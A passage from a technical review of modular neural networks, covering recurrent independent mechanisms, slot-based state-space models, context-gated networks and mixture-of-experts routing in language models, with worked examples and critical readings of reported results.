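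The paper also adds some evidence on specialisation. In one memory task, module 5 was always active as the agent approached the goal, and module 2 was always active as it neared the junction at the end of a corridor. Every module was used. When the researchers randomly switched off one of the three active modules, the agent took 243 frames to finish 20 episodes instead of 192. With two switched off, it took 2,179. This test shows only that the agent needs at least two active modules. Madan and colleagues present it as evidence that the active modules have specific roles, but it did not compare which abilities the agent lost when different modules were switched off.

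### Shared rules for separate objects

Giving every module its own weights is wasteful when several objects obey the same rules, as two balls do. In *Object Files and Schemata*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) avoided this with SCOFF, a model that splits each module in two. An object file holds the state of one object, and a schema is a set of recurrent weights that any object file can use. At each step, the model applies every schema to each object file, and attention picks one of the results. Only that result is used, but training computes gradients as if the choice were soft, so the other schemata also receive gradients, unlike inactive modules in a RIM network. SCOFF generalised better than RIMs when the task required repeating one operation more often than in training. The networks learned to add two or four numbers in streams of 50 and were then tested on streams of 200. With two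 numbers, RIMs had an error of 0.0007 and SCOFF 0.0005, but with ten numbers, RIMs had an error of 0.89, SCOFF 0.05 and an LSTM 11.4. In a maze task, a SCOFF agent trained in rooms of 6×6 squares and tested in rooms of 10×10 succeeded on 82% of trials, against 56% for a GRU and 74% for a GRU with as many parameters as SCOFF. The SCOFF agent had only one object file, so its advantage came from switching between schemata and not from dividing the state.

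*Neural Production Systems* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) applies rules sparsely. A slot selects one rule, which is a small network with its own weights, and one other slot for the rule to use as context. The rule then changes only the slot that selected it. A slot can also pick a null rule and stay as it is, or the model can update a single slot at a time. When the input specified which of four transformations to apply to a handwritten digit, the network used a different rule for each in all 20,000 cases. In a second task, the network had to infer which of four arithmetic operations had produced the data. With five rules available, it used one rule for more than 99% of the subtractions on one coordinate, but the most common rule for each of the two additions covered only 66% and 70% of cases. Didolkar and colleagues also trained models on videos of four balls and tested them on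 six to eight. They measured performance with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if a model assigns every ball perfectly to its own slot and about 0 if it assigns them at random. The best version dropped from 0.85 to 0.36, and a version of SCOFF with added competition between slots dropped from 0.84 to 0.26. The rules therefore helped with extra balls, but the score still fell by more than half, and the figures average only two runs.

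### A small shared memory

In RIMs, BRIMs and SCOFF, every reader can match its query against every other module. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced this pairwise exchange with a small common memory. They drew on global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which specialised parts of the brain compete to place information in a limited workspace that then makes it available to all of them. In a RIM network with a workspace, a step runs as follows:

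1. The modules compete for the input through attention, and the winners update their states.
2. Only the winners write to the workspace. Each memory slot uses its current content as a query and takes a weighted mixture of what the winners offer, with gates that control how much old content it keeps.
3. Every module, active or not, reads from the workspace and adds what it reads to its state.

The broadcast lets inactive modules receive messages, but it also changes their states. RIMs were suited to storing digits over a long gap because the states of inactive modules stayed exactly the same.

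The cost of pairwise attention grows with the square of the number of modules, since n modules that read from each other need n² matching scores. Suppose all n modules write to a workspace with m slots, and that the slots also read their own old contents, as in the published pseudocode. Writing takes m(m + n) scores and reading takes nm, for a total of 2nm + m². With a fixed m, the cost grows only in proportion to n:

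| Modules | Pairwise attention | Workspace with four slots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 96 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 816 |

With the six modules typical of RIM experiments, a workspace requires more matching scores than pairwise attention. The numbers are equal at about ten modules, and the workspace requires far fewer only with many more modules.

The case for a workspace in small networks must rest on accuracy. When the researchers added one to SCOFF and trained it on bouncing balls, the adjusted Rand index depended strongly on the number of memory slots. It was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.49 with four, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. The researchers take the drop at ten slots as support for limiting the workspace's capacity, but the sharp peak also means that a designer has to find the right size by trial.

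Goyal and colleagues also repeated the Atari transfer test from the original RIM experiments, using networks of ten modules. The agents trained on one game for 10 million steps and then on another for 10 million more. Over 36 pairs of games, the median ratio of the score with the workspace to the score without it was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. They suggest that dividing knowledge better among the modules made the second game easier to learn and did less harm to performance on the first. The gain on the first game could also mean that the agents with a workspace learned that game better to begin with.

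### State-space models with slots

Each of the models so far has to process a sequence one step after another, which makes training on long sequences slow. State-space models avoid this. In their basic form, they follow

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t e_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where e_t is the input, h_t the state and y_t the output. In recent versions such as Mamba, the matrices A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the current input, so the model can emphasise some inputs and ignore others. But they do not depend on the state, and the update has no tanh around it. Two steps therefore combine into

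h_2 = A_2 A_1 h_0 + A_2 B_1 e_1 + B_2 e_2

and a program can work out the products for different stretches of a sequence at the same time and join them afterwards. An LSTM has to finish one step before it starts the next, because its gates depend on the previous state. So does a RIM network, whose ranking depends on the modules' states. The state-dependent selection at the centre of the RIM design is what rules out this kind of parallel training.

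*Slot State Space Models* keeps the division of the state and makes it compatible with parallel training. Its model, SlotSSM, divides the input, the state and the output among K slots, and gives each matrix a block-diagonal form:

A_t = diag(A(s_t¹), …, A(s_tᴷ))

Here s_tᵏ is the part of the input that belongs to slot k. Every entry of A_t, B_t and C_t that would connect two slots is zero, so a slot's new state depends only on its own input and previous state. The function A is the same for every slot, but its value differs because the slots' inputs differ.

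Unlike an ordinary recurrent network, a single-state model built from Mamba has no direct recurrent connections between units for SlotSSM's blocks to remove, because Mamba's recurrent matrix is already diagonal. The single-state model instead mixes units in the layers between state updates and by letting the whole input determine all the matrices. SlotSSM removes most of this mixing and confines the rest to one place.

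A layer of SlotSSM has up to three parts:

1. A slot encoder turns the input into one vector per slot. It uses learned query vectors that read the input, such as patches of an image, through a small transformer. Later layers need one only if the number of slots changes.
2. The slots update their states through the block-diagonal equations. In practice, the program runs the same Mamba block on all slots in parallel.
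3. A slot mixer lets the slots read from one another through self-attention, and then a small feedforward network processes each slot separately.

Every slot goes through every part of the model at every step. The researchers call the interactions between slots sparse because slots interact only in the attention step. By a simple count, though, these interactions are denser than in a RIM network. With six slots, all 36 pairs of reader and source are in use, compared with 24 in a RIM network with four of six modules active.

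### RIMs retested on bouncing balls

The SlotSSM paper compares its model with RIMs on videos of white balls that bounce off one another. Each model trained on 20-frame sequences, then received 10 frames and predicted the next 20 from its own output. All the models with a divided state had six slots, and the RIM network, which came from its designers' published code, had four active modules. The models were about the same size except for the RIM network, which was larger because each module had its own weights.

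SlotSSM had the lowest error, slightly ahead of a transformer with slots. The RIM network came next, followed by the state-space models and transformers with a single state. One single-state model had the same slot encoder and decoder as SlotSSM but joined the slots into one vector for the state update. It did much worse than SlotSSM, so the benefit came from keeping the states separate over time and not from dividing the input and output alone.

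The result supports part of the original case for RIMs, since RIMs outperformed every single-state model even where the gap between the two designs was largest. But the test videos were of the same kind as the training videos, so the result shows that a divided state helps to predict familiar scenes. Unlike the original experiments, the comparison did not test whether a divided state helps when there are more balls or when parts of the scene are hidden.

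### Blinking balls and a failure at every length

The researchers built a harder test, the Blinking Color Balls benchmark, to combine tracking with long memory. The model receives 5 or 10 frames of bouncing balls. In each frame, one randomly chosen ball has one of five colours and the others are white. The model must then generate the next frame with every ball in the correct position and colour. In one version, the correct colour is the first one the ball had. In the other, it is the one the ball had most often, with ties going to the earliest. A ball that never had a colour stays white.

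The researchers made the sequences long by cutting each frame into 16, 64 or 256 patches and feeding them to the model one at a time. Five frames of 16 patches make a sequence of 80 steps, and ten frames of 256 patches make 2,560. A ball may be spread over several patches, so the model has to identify which patches belong to the same ball and retain information about its past.

| Model | Result on sequences of 80 to 2,560 steps |
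|---|---|
| SlotSSM | Lower error than the single-state model, SlotRNN and RIMs at every length |
| Transformer with slots | Competitive up to 640 steps, then could not run |
| Single-state state-space model | Fairly low error at 80 and 160 steps, much worse beyond 320 |
| SlotRNN | Fairly low error at 80 and 160 steps, much worse beyond 320 |
| RIM network | Failed at every length |

In sample predictions at 80 steps, RIMs put the balls in the right places but coloured them all white, the most common colour. They had learned the motion, which can be predicted from the last two frames, but not the colour rule, which depends on the whole sequence. Sequence length alone can't explain the failure, because RIMs had copied digits perfectly across a gap of 200 steps in the original experiments. The copying task only required the network to remember what it had read, whereas this task required it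 to link each patch to a ball and keep count.

The researchers think RIMs were probably hard to train because each module has separate weights. Their evidence is a comparison with SlotRNN, a model they built for this purpose and describe as a RIM network whose slots share the same GRU weights and all update at every step. The slots exchange information through self-attention. SlotRNN was more stable in training and more accurate than RIMs.

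However, SlotRNN differs from a RIM network in both respects at once. The two models fill only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Only some modules update | All modules update |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | RIM network: failed | Not tried |
| Shared weights | Not tried | SlotRNN: learned the shorter sequences |

Sparse updates could equally be the cause. Because inactive modules get no direct signal to raise their scores, a network might never learn to activate the right ones for the rare patches that contain colour. Lin's results on moving digits, where full activation worked better, point to this explanation. Testing the two missing combinations would show which explanation is right.

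The researchers also tried a 3D task from the CATER benchmark, where a model must predict which of 36 squares a small golden object ends up in, even if another object covers it. They left out recurrent networks because, in preliminary runs, these were unstable on long videos and tended to give the same output every time. The figures are the share of videos in which the model's first choice was right, with and without pretraining on video reconstruction.

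| Model | Trained on the task only | Pretrained first |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state state-space model | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| Transformer with slots | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| SlotSSM | 25.6% | 54.7% |
| Object-centric SlotSSM | 61.6% | 69.3% |

In every layer of the object-centric version, the slots compete for each part of the image, as in slot attention. This version did far better than the plain one, especially without pretraining. This line of models therefore still uses competition, but to determine which slot reads which part of the input rather than which slots update.

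### Separate states without sparse activation

SlotSSM kept RIM's separate states but dropped its sparse activation and separate weights. Its results make it unlikely that either dropped feature is necessary for predicting scenes with several objects. Because all slots use the same weights, none of them can specialise by learning a function that the others lack. They can still specialise in what they store, for example by each following a different ball.

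Sharing weights across slots suits balls that obey the same laws better than using separate modules does. It suits a scene less well if its parts follow different laws, such as a ball and a pendulum, because the shared weights then have to contain both laws and each slot has to apply the right one based on its input. SCOFF and Neural Production Systems fall between the two designs, because they store several rules separately and let each slot select among them.

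The original argument for sparse activation was that it helps a network cope with changed conditions. SlotSSM has not been tested under such conditions, since no experiment in its paper adds disturbances like the noise in the simulated runner's joints, or objects that were absent from training. Dense updates have done better at learning tasks, but the evidence that sparse updates protect a network against disturbances comes only from RIMs.

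### Inferred contexts and reusable components

A model from October 2025 takes almost the opposite approach to SlotSSM, with a single state and weights selected by context. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, studied neuroscience tasks in which a subject watches a fixation point, sees a stimulus, sometimes waits, and then responds. They call these phases epochs, and different tasks arrange the same epochs in different orders.

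Their model has two systems. One infers which epoch is under way, and the other, a recurrent network, carries out the computation. For each epoch z, the recurrent network has a component U_z V_zᵀ, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. With 100 units and a width of 3, a component takes 600 weights instead of 10,000. The recurrent weights at step t are

W_t = Σ_z p_t(z) U_z V_zᵀ

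where p_t(z) is the probability that the first system gives to epoch z. If it is 90% sure of the response epoch and gives 10% to the memory epoch, the network runs on a nine-to-one mixture of the two components. The input and output weights change in the same way.

In a RIM network, the same task error trains the modules and the attention that selects them, so the network has to learn the selection while the modules are still changing. Shan and colleagues trained one system separately to model the statistics of the inputs and the correct responses, and used its output to steer a second. The first system learned one trial at a time, added new epochs to its list as they appeared, and did not need to know in advance how many there would be.

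The model learned six tasks in sequence, without returning to earlier ones, and stayed accurate on all of them. An ordinary recurrent network quickly forgot earlier tasks, although it had about twice as many weights. A model in which another network scaled the recurrent components, trained as a whole on the task error, also forgot them. That model only loosely resembles a RIM network, but its failure suggests that having components that a context can select is not enough, and that how the model learns to select them also matters.

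Shan and colleagues also ran a real test of compositional generalisation, with one combination held out:

| | No delay before the response | Delay before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Respond towards the stimulus | Training | Training |
| Respond away from it | Training | New task |

After the model had trained on the three other tasks, its recurrent weights were frozen, so only the system that infers epochs could learn the new task. The model reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three other methods, which could change all their weights, reached only 53%, 56% and 64% after 512 trials. Since the recurrent weights stayed the same, the model must have solved the new task by using components it had already learned in a new order.

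The test favours the model because the data came from exactly the kind of process that the first system assumes, and the model received a label identifying the current task. It still needed some trials of the new task, so it did not recombine its knowledge without practice. Shan and colleagues also note that the model can't distinguish epochs that have the same inputs and correct responses, which is why it merged the fixation and memory epochs.

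### Gates inferred for each task

Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, applied a similar idea to networks without recurrence in October 2026. Each layer contains several subnetworks, and the output of layer i is

h_i = Σ_k Γ_k ⊙ (W_k φ(h_{i−1}))

plus a noise term, where W_k holds the weights of subnetwork k, φ is a simple nonlinear function and Γ_k is a list of gates, one for each unit. All tasks share the weights, but each task has its own gates. The context that selects the subnetworks is therefore a small set of labelled examples from the task, and the choice holds for the whole task rather than for a single time step.

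The model can compute the gates with a formula instead of gradient descent. For one gate, let b measure how well the subnetwork's output matches what the layer still needs to produce, and let a be the average square of that output. The best gate is (|b| − α)/a, with the sign of b, or zero if |b| is smaller than the threshold α. With a = 1 and α = 0.1, a match of 0.3 gives a gate of 0.2, and a match of 0.05 switches the subnetwork off. Training on a task doesn't change the weights of subnetworks that are off for it, which protects what they learned earlier.

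Meta-RIMs and the gated model both change the selection of modules quickly, but Meta-RIMs also adapts the modules' weights quickly, while the gated model learns them slowly. Selection can look slow in Meta-RIMs because the weights that compute the attention scores learn slowly, but the selection itself still changes at every step with the input and the modules' states. In the gated model, no learned function computes the gates, so the gates are the selection.

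Njupoun and colleagues trained their model on a sequence of tasks in which it had to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. They then froze the weights and let only the gates adapt to each test task, using 64 examples. For MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the average accuracies were:

| Test task | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of familiar classes, such as 1 and 4 | 95.6% | 89.5% |
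| A task left out of training altogether | 85.1% | 64.3% |

On the digit pairs from training, the model scored 97.8%, against 30.1% for ordinary training and 45.6% for a standard method of reducing forgetting. It scored nearly as high on new pairs, at 95.6%. Part of that accuracy must come from the general usefulness of the learned features, because the gates alone reached 85.1% on digits that the model had not trained on. The 10.5-point gap between these two scores is a better measure of what familiarity with the parts added. For photographs, the gap was about 25 points.

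The gates also reflected how the tasks were related. On digits, tasks with the same pair of classes had almost identical gates, while tasks with no class in common had almost entirely different ones. The pattern for photographs was similar but looser. This is closer to a stable match between subnetworks and parts of the task than the original RIM experiments showed, but the parts are image classes, not processes that unfold over time. Njupoun and colleagues leave sequence models to future work.

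## Conditional activation in transformers and mixture-of-experts models

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information across positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In 2021, researchers who had also worked on RIMs published two designs that divide this work among modules. Many of today's large language models also use only some of their weights for each token, but through mixture-of-experts layers, which have a separate history and a different purpose.

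### Competing modules in a transformer

Lamb, He and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms*, split the vector at each position among several modules with separate weights. One layer works as follows:

1. Each module computes a score from its own part of the vector. A softmax over the modules turns the scores at that position into weights that add up to 1.
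2. Each module reads from its counterparts at other positions, multiplies what it has read by its weight and adds the result to its state.
3. The modules at the same position exchange information through a small attention step.
4. Each module runs its own feed-forward network.

If two modules score 1 and −1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The modules compete for weight, as in slot attention, but none is ever inactive. The second module still adds 12% of what it read, and both modules run steps 3 and 4 in full.

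The modules specialised clearly on images with a handwritten digit on the left and an unrelated small photograph on the right. With two modules, one came to dominate on the digit and the other on the photograph, though early in training they had mostly divided the pixels into light and dark. On speech recordings, two modules separated speech from other sounds.

Only one of the experiments tested the models under changed conditions. Lamb and colleagues trained models to remove noise from speech and tested them on recordings with other kinds of noise. The table gives a standard speech quality score, where higher is better.

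| Model | Familiar noise | Unfamiliar noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.727 | 2.517 |
| Two modules, no competition | 2.754 | Not reported |
| Two modules, competition | 2.742 | 2.575 |
| Four modules, no competition | Not reported | 2.503 |
| Four modules, competition | 2.730 | 2.540 |

Lamb and colleagues conclude that competition seems crucial under unfamiliar conditions. The only direct comparison is between the two models with four modules, where competition raised the score by 0.037. Most of the improvement over the untreated recordings, which scored 1.970, was common to all the models, and the table includes no measure of spread. On familiar noise, competition slightly lowered the score of the two-module model. In tests with the language model BERT, competition helped on three of five tasks and hurt on the other two.

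### Neural Interpreters

Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, designed modules that a network can apply several times and in different orders. They call the modules functions. Each function has a signature, a vector that determines which inputs it accepts, and a code, a vector that determines how it processes them. An input element, such as an image patch, passes through the functions like this:

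1. A small network computes the element's type, a vector of the same length as the signatures.
2. The model measures the similarity between the type and each signature. A function gets access to the element only if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. A network shared by all functions processes the element once for each function with access, and that function's code adjusts the network's weights.
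4. The model adds the results to the element, weighted by similarity.

The weights are proportional to exp(−(1 − s)/σ), where s is the similarity and σ is a learned number. Suppose three functions have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and σ is 0.5. The first two functions get weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the third gets no access to the element because it is below the threshold. An element that matches no function passes through unchanged, whereas a RIM network always updates k_A modules. Gondal and colleagues suggest fixing the signatures at their random starting values to avoid a form of collapse in which every element goes to every function.

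The first experiment tested whether the functions could be recombined. Each task was a formula built from AND, OR and NOT, adapted to numbers between 0 and 1. The model trained on 20 formulas and then adapted to ten new ones. When it learned only a new output token for each formula, its R² was 0.920. When it could also relearn which elements went to which functions, R² rose to 0.986, and when it could change everything, to 0.995. Changing the routing thus gave 87% of the improvement that came from changing everything, while leaving the functions' codes fixed, which suggests that the functions had learned reusable operations. But the model still needed many examples of each new formula.

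A harder test used visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the model chooses one of eight panels to complete a grid. Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The panels in each grid follow rules such as "the shapes grow in size". The test puzzles either followed the same rules as the training puzzles or differed from them in specific ways.

| Change in the test puzzles | Neural Interpreter, familiar puzzles | Neural Interpreter, test puzzles | Ordinary transformer, test puzzles |
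|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Values between those in training | 87.9% | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| New pairs of rules | 68.6% | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| New pairs of attributes | 69.5% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
| New rules | 79.9% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Values outside the training range | 91.8% | 19.4% | 16.4% |

The Neural Interpreter beat the ordinary transformer in every row, but its largest lead, 4.3 points, came on puzzles with no change. On new pairs of rules, the clearest test of recombination, its accuracy fell by 23.4 points and the transformer's by 23.5. The modules helped the model solve puzzles in general, but barely reduced the accuracy lost when rules were recombined.

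### Routing a token among experts

Mixture-of-experts models are much older than RIMs. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) described a gating network that learned to divide the training cases among several small networks, and Jordan and Jacobs published a hierarchical version in 1994. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made the gating sparse, so that a layer could hold up to thousands of experts and run only a handful for each example. Their paper appeared more than two years before the first version of the RIM paper, so today's expert layers do not descend from RIMs.

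In a language model, the experts replace the feed-forward block of a transformer layer. For a token with vector x, a typical layer works in four steps:

1. The router, usually a single weight matrix with one row per expert, multiplies each row by x to get one score per expert.
2. A softmax over the experts turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The k experts with the highest probabilities run, and the others do nothing.
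4. The layer adds up the outputs of these k experts, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2 and x is (2, 1):

| Expert | Row of the router | Score | Probability | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.14 | No |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.03 | No |

If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 1), the layer's output is (0.61, 0.22). Some models rescale the probabilities of the chosen experts so they add up to 1, which would give (0.73, 0.27).

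An expert that doesn't run gets no training from that token, so mixture-of-experts models are prone to the same kind of collapse as other modular networks. Most of them counter it with a load-balancing loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common form:

L = n Σ_i f_i P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives to expert i. Suppose the router picks one expert per token and gives every token the probabilities in the table. Expert 1 then gets every token, and the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.61 = 2.44. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of 0.25, the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. Training on this loss therefore lowers the probabilities of overused experts.

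The load-balancing loss depends only on how many tokens each expert gets, not on which ones. It would be 1 if one expert received all the mathematics, another all the computer code and so on, in equal amounts, but it would also be 1 if the router spread the tokens evenly but arbitrarily. Load balancing can therefore keep every expert in use without making any of them specialise in a meaningful way.

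The load-balancing loss can work against specialisation by topic. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch may cover only a few topics. If a batch of 1,000 tokens comes entirely from medical texts and there are four experts, the loss pushes the router to send about 250 tokens to each, so no expert can specialise in medicine.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse the same load-balancing pressure mathematically. They write each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all tokens and ξ is specific to each one. If μ raised expert 1's score more than the others', every token would be more likely to go to expert 1. To balance the load, the router has to give μ nearly the same score for every expert, so μ has almost no effect after the softmax. In small batches, μ may mostly reflect the topic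 of the batch and change from one batch to the next. They suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches use the same experts for every topic.

### RIM modules and experts compared

Both designs make a hard top-k choice that depends on the input, but they differ in most other respects:

| | RIM module | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Recurrent cell with its own state | Feed-forward block without a state |
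| What determines selection | The input and the module's own state | The token's vector, scored by one router |
| When not selected | Keeps its state, which active modules can read | Does nothing |
| Exchange with the others | Active modules read from all modules | The layer adds up the outputs |
| Protection against collapse | No term in the training objective | Usually a load-balancing loss |
| Main purpose | Better generalisation | More weights for the same computation |

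The most important difference is that a RIM module has its own memory, whereas an expert's output depends only on the vector it receives. A RIM module that has been inactive for 1,000 steps still holds what it stored before then.

Expert selection depends on context only through the token's vector, which contains information that attention has gathered from earlier tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the experts that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b selected for the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The selected experts were largely the same in both contexts in the first layer, but overlapped less in later layers.

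Experts also compete in the softmax itself, as slots do in slot attention, while RIM modules compete only in the ranking.

Unlike the published RIM implementation, mixture-of-experts layers save computation by running only the experts they select. A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts does about 6% of the work of running them all. Developers can therefore add experts without increasing the computation per token, although every expert must still stay in memory.

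### What experts in language models specialise in

Some researchers think each expert handles a broad domain such as biology or computer code, while others think routing mostly follows the identity or grammatical role of individual tokens. Several studies from 2026 suggest that both views are too simple.

Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts a standard model used for them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the tokens of a single document were spread over many groups. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the model's accuracy on questions about that subject fell by about 10 percentage points.

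Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks. They used a language model to label each expert from the passages where it had the strongest effect. In OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one expert completes chemical terms after a fragment such as "-amine", another continues the language of patents, and a third closes brackets in LaTeX.

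To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues generated new sentences that should activate a particular expert and make it promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert for sentences written for other experts. They also offer weaker evidence that experts have narrow tasks rather than broad domains. They sorted the vocabulary into groups and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But merging groups generally shrinks this kind of measure, so part of the gap would appear whatever the experts did.

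Lasy and colleagues, by contrast, found that most experts had several unrelated jobs. For each expert, they found the 20 features of a token's vector that best predicted whether the router would choose that expert, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. A true domain expert's features would all fall into one cluster, while features picked at random would cover 16.6 on average. The experts' features covered an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they were only somewhat more related than chance would produce. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combining unrelated jobs can be efficient because an expert seldom needs to do two of them for the same token.

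The two accounts may be compatible, because Herbst's labels describe the passages where an expert has its strongest effect, while Lasy's method covers everything that predicts when the expert is selected. An expert that closes brackets could also process many other tokens on which it has less effect.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons in the experts' feed-forward networks. In six models, they ranked the neurons by how much they contributed to processing text from a domain and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

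Most experts held important neurons for several domains, but for each domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons important only to that domain. The router sent these experts a larger share of tokens from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. This link arises partly because the neuron score includes the routing weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the median correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it remained positive in every model.

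Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain why experts seldom match categories that people would choose. The router is a linear map, so it gives similar scores to tokens with similar vectors and sends them to similar sets of experts. An expert's specialisation therefore depends on how the model arranges its vectors, which is hard to interpret in any language model. In their tests, the experts used by two models answering the same mathematics question overlapped by only about 60%, no more than for two different questions.

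Experts specialise by the standard set for RIMs, because their preferences persist on new text. But these preferences usually match small linguistic operations or loose collections of features, and a single domain often depends on many experts.

### Training experts for whole domains

Changing how a model is trained can produce experts that specialise in whole domains. In Wang, Bhagia and Min's EMO model, all tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. The model averages the router's probabilities over the document, keeps the d experts with the highest averages and lets each token choose only among those. For example, it might select 32 of 128 experts for a document and then 8 of the 32 for each token. The researchers varied d between documents because a model trained with one pool size worked poorly with others.

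This rule conflicts with load balancing over small batches, which spreads each document across the experts. The researchers therefore computed the load-balancing loss over many more documents at once, so that the model used all experts evenly across documents but only a few within each one.

EMO needed document boundaries but no domain labels. Its tokens grouped into topics such as health, politics and film reviews. With only a quarter of the experts, chosen for the subject, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by 10. With an eighth, the drops were 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the standard model scored 42.4%. On grade-school mathematics problems, EMO scored 12.0% and the standard model 13.9%. Selecting experts for a whole document produced more usable modules than selecting them for each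 token separately, but slightly lowered scores on some tests.

### Experts trained separately

Other researchers train the experts apart and combine them later. Ai2 researchers developed FlexOlmo for organisations that can't share their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, started from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on public text. Each organisation then does the following:

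1. It copies the public model's feed-forward blocks to create a new expert next to the originals.
2. It trains the copy on its own data, along with one new router row, while the rest of the model stays frozen.
3. It hands over the expert and the router row, but not the data.

The combined model contains all the experts and stacks their router rows into one matrix. Each new expert was trained alongside only the public one, so the router never learned to choose between, say, the mathematics expert and the code expert. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from each new expert's score, so that it has to beat the public expert by a margin.

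They simulated seven such organisations with separate datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, and tested the result on 31 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 41.8 |
| Best earlier method of combining the models | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, no joint training | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned on public data | 52.4 |

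On MMLU, no single expert scored above 56.5%, but the combination reached 58.8% without any joint training, so it did more than pick the best expert for each question. In a smaller version with four experts, training the experts alongside the frozen public one raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7. A model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, so keeping the data separate lowered performance, although the joint model also used about twice the computation.

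The router sent mathematics text mostly to the mathematics and public experts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed. This result is close to the independence that Goyal and colleagues wanted from RIM modules, but the specialisation comes from the separate datasets rather than from competition.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, merged them with the original model, which served as a fifth expert, and then trained only the router. The merged model averaged 49.1 across seven categories. Retraining the original model on all the new data scored 47.8, or 50.5 with an extra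 stage that requires returning to an earlier version of the model.

One expert could also be replaced without retraining the others. A better code expert raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, while chat improved by 1.9 points and the other five categories changed by at most 0.5. The experts thus barely influence one another, as the independent mechanisms assumption requires.

### Routing for new combinations

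Having useful experts doesn't guarantee that the router will choose the right ones. Morrison and colleagues' model shows this when fewer than all five experts run for each token:

| Experts running | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

Before the merger, the mathematics expert and the original model together scored 55.8 on mathematics, so two experts should be enough for a mathematics question. The merged model scored only 23.4 with two, probably because the router ranked the mathematics expert too low on many tokens. When all five experts run, the router only has to weight them, so its mistakes do less harm. FlexOlmo's router did better, since running more than four of its eight experts did not improve the model's MMLU score.

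Unfamiliar input can also make routers less certain. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary text, the routers' highest probabilities fell. The layer still runs the top k experts, however low their probabilities. Scrambling text is an extreme change, though, so this result provides little evidence about how routers handle new combinations of familiar parts.

Robot control comes closer to testing such combinations, because its tasks consist of recognisable steps. In *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the router activated similar experts when two tasks shared a phase, such as approaching or picking up an object, even though the objects and scenes differed. Recombination requires such reuse, but this result doesn't show that the router would choose the right experts for a new sequence of steps.

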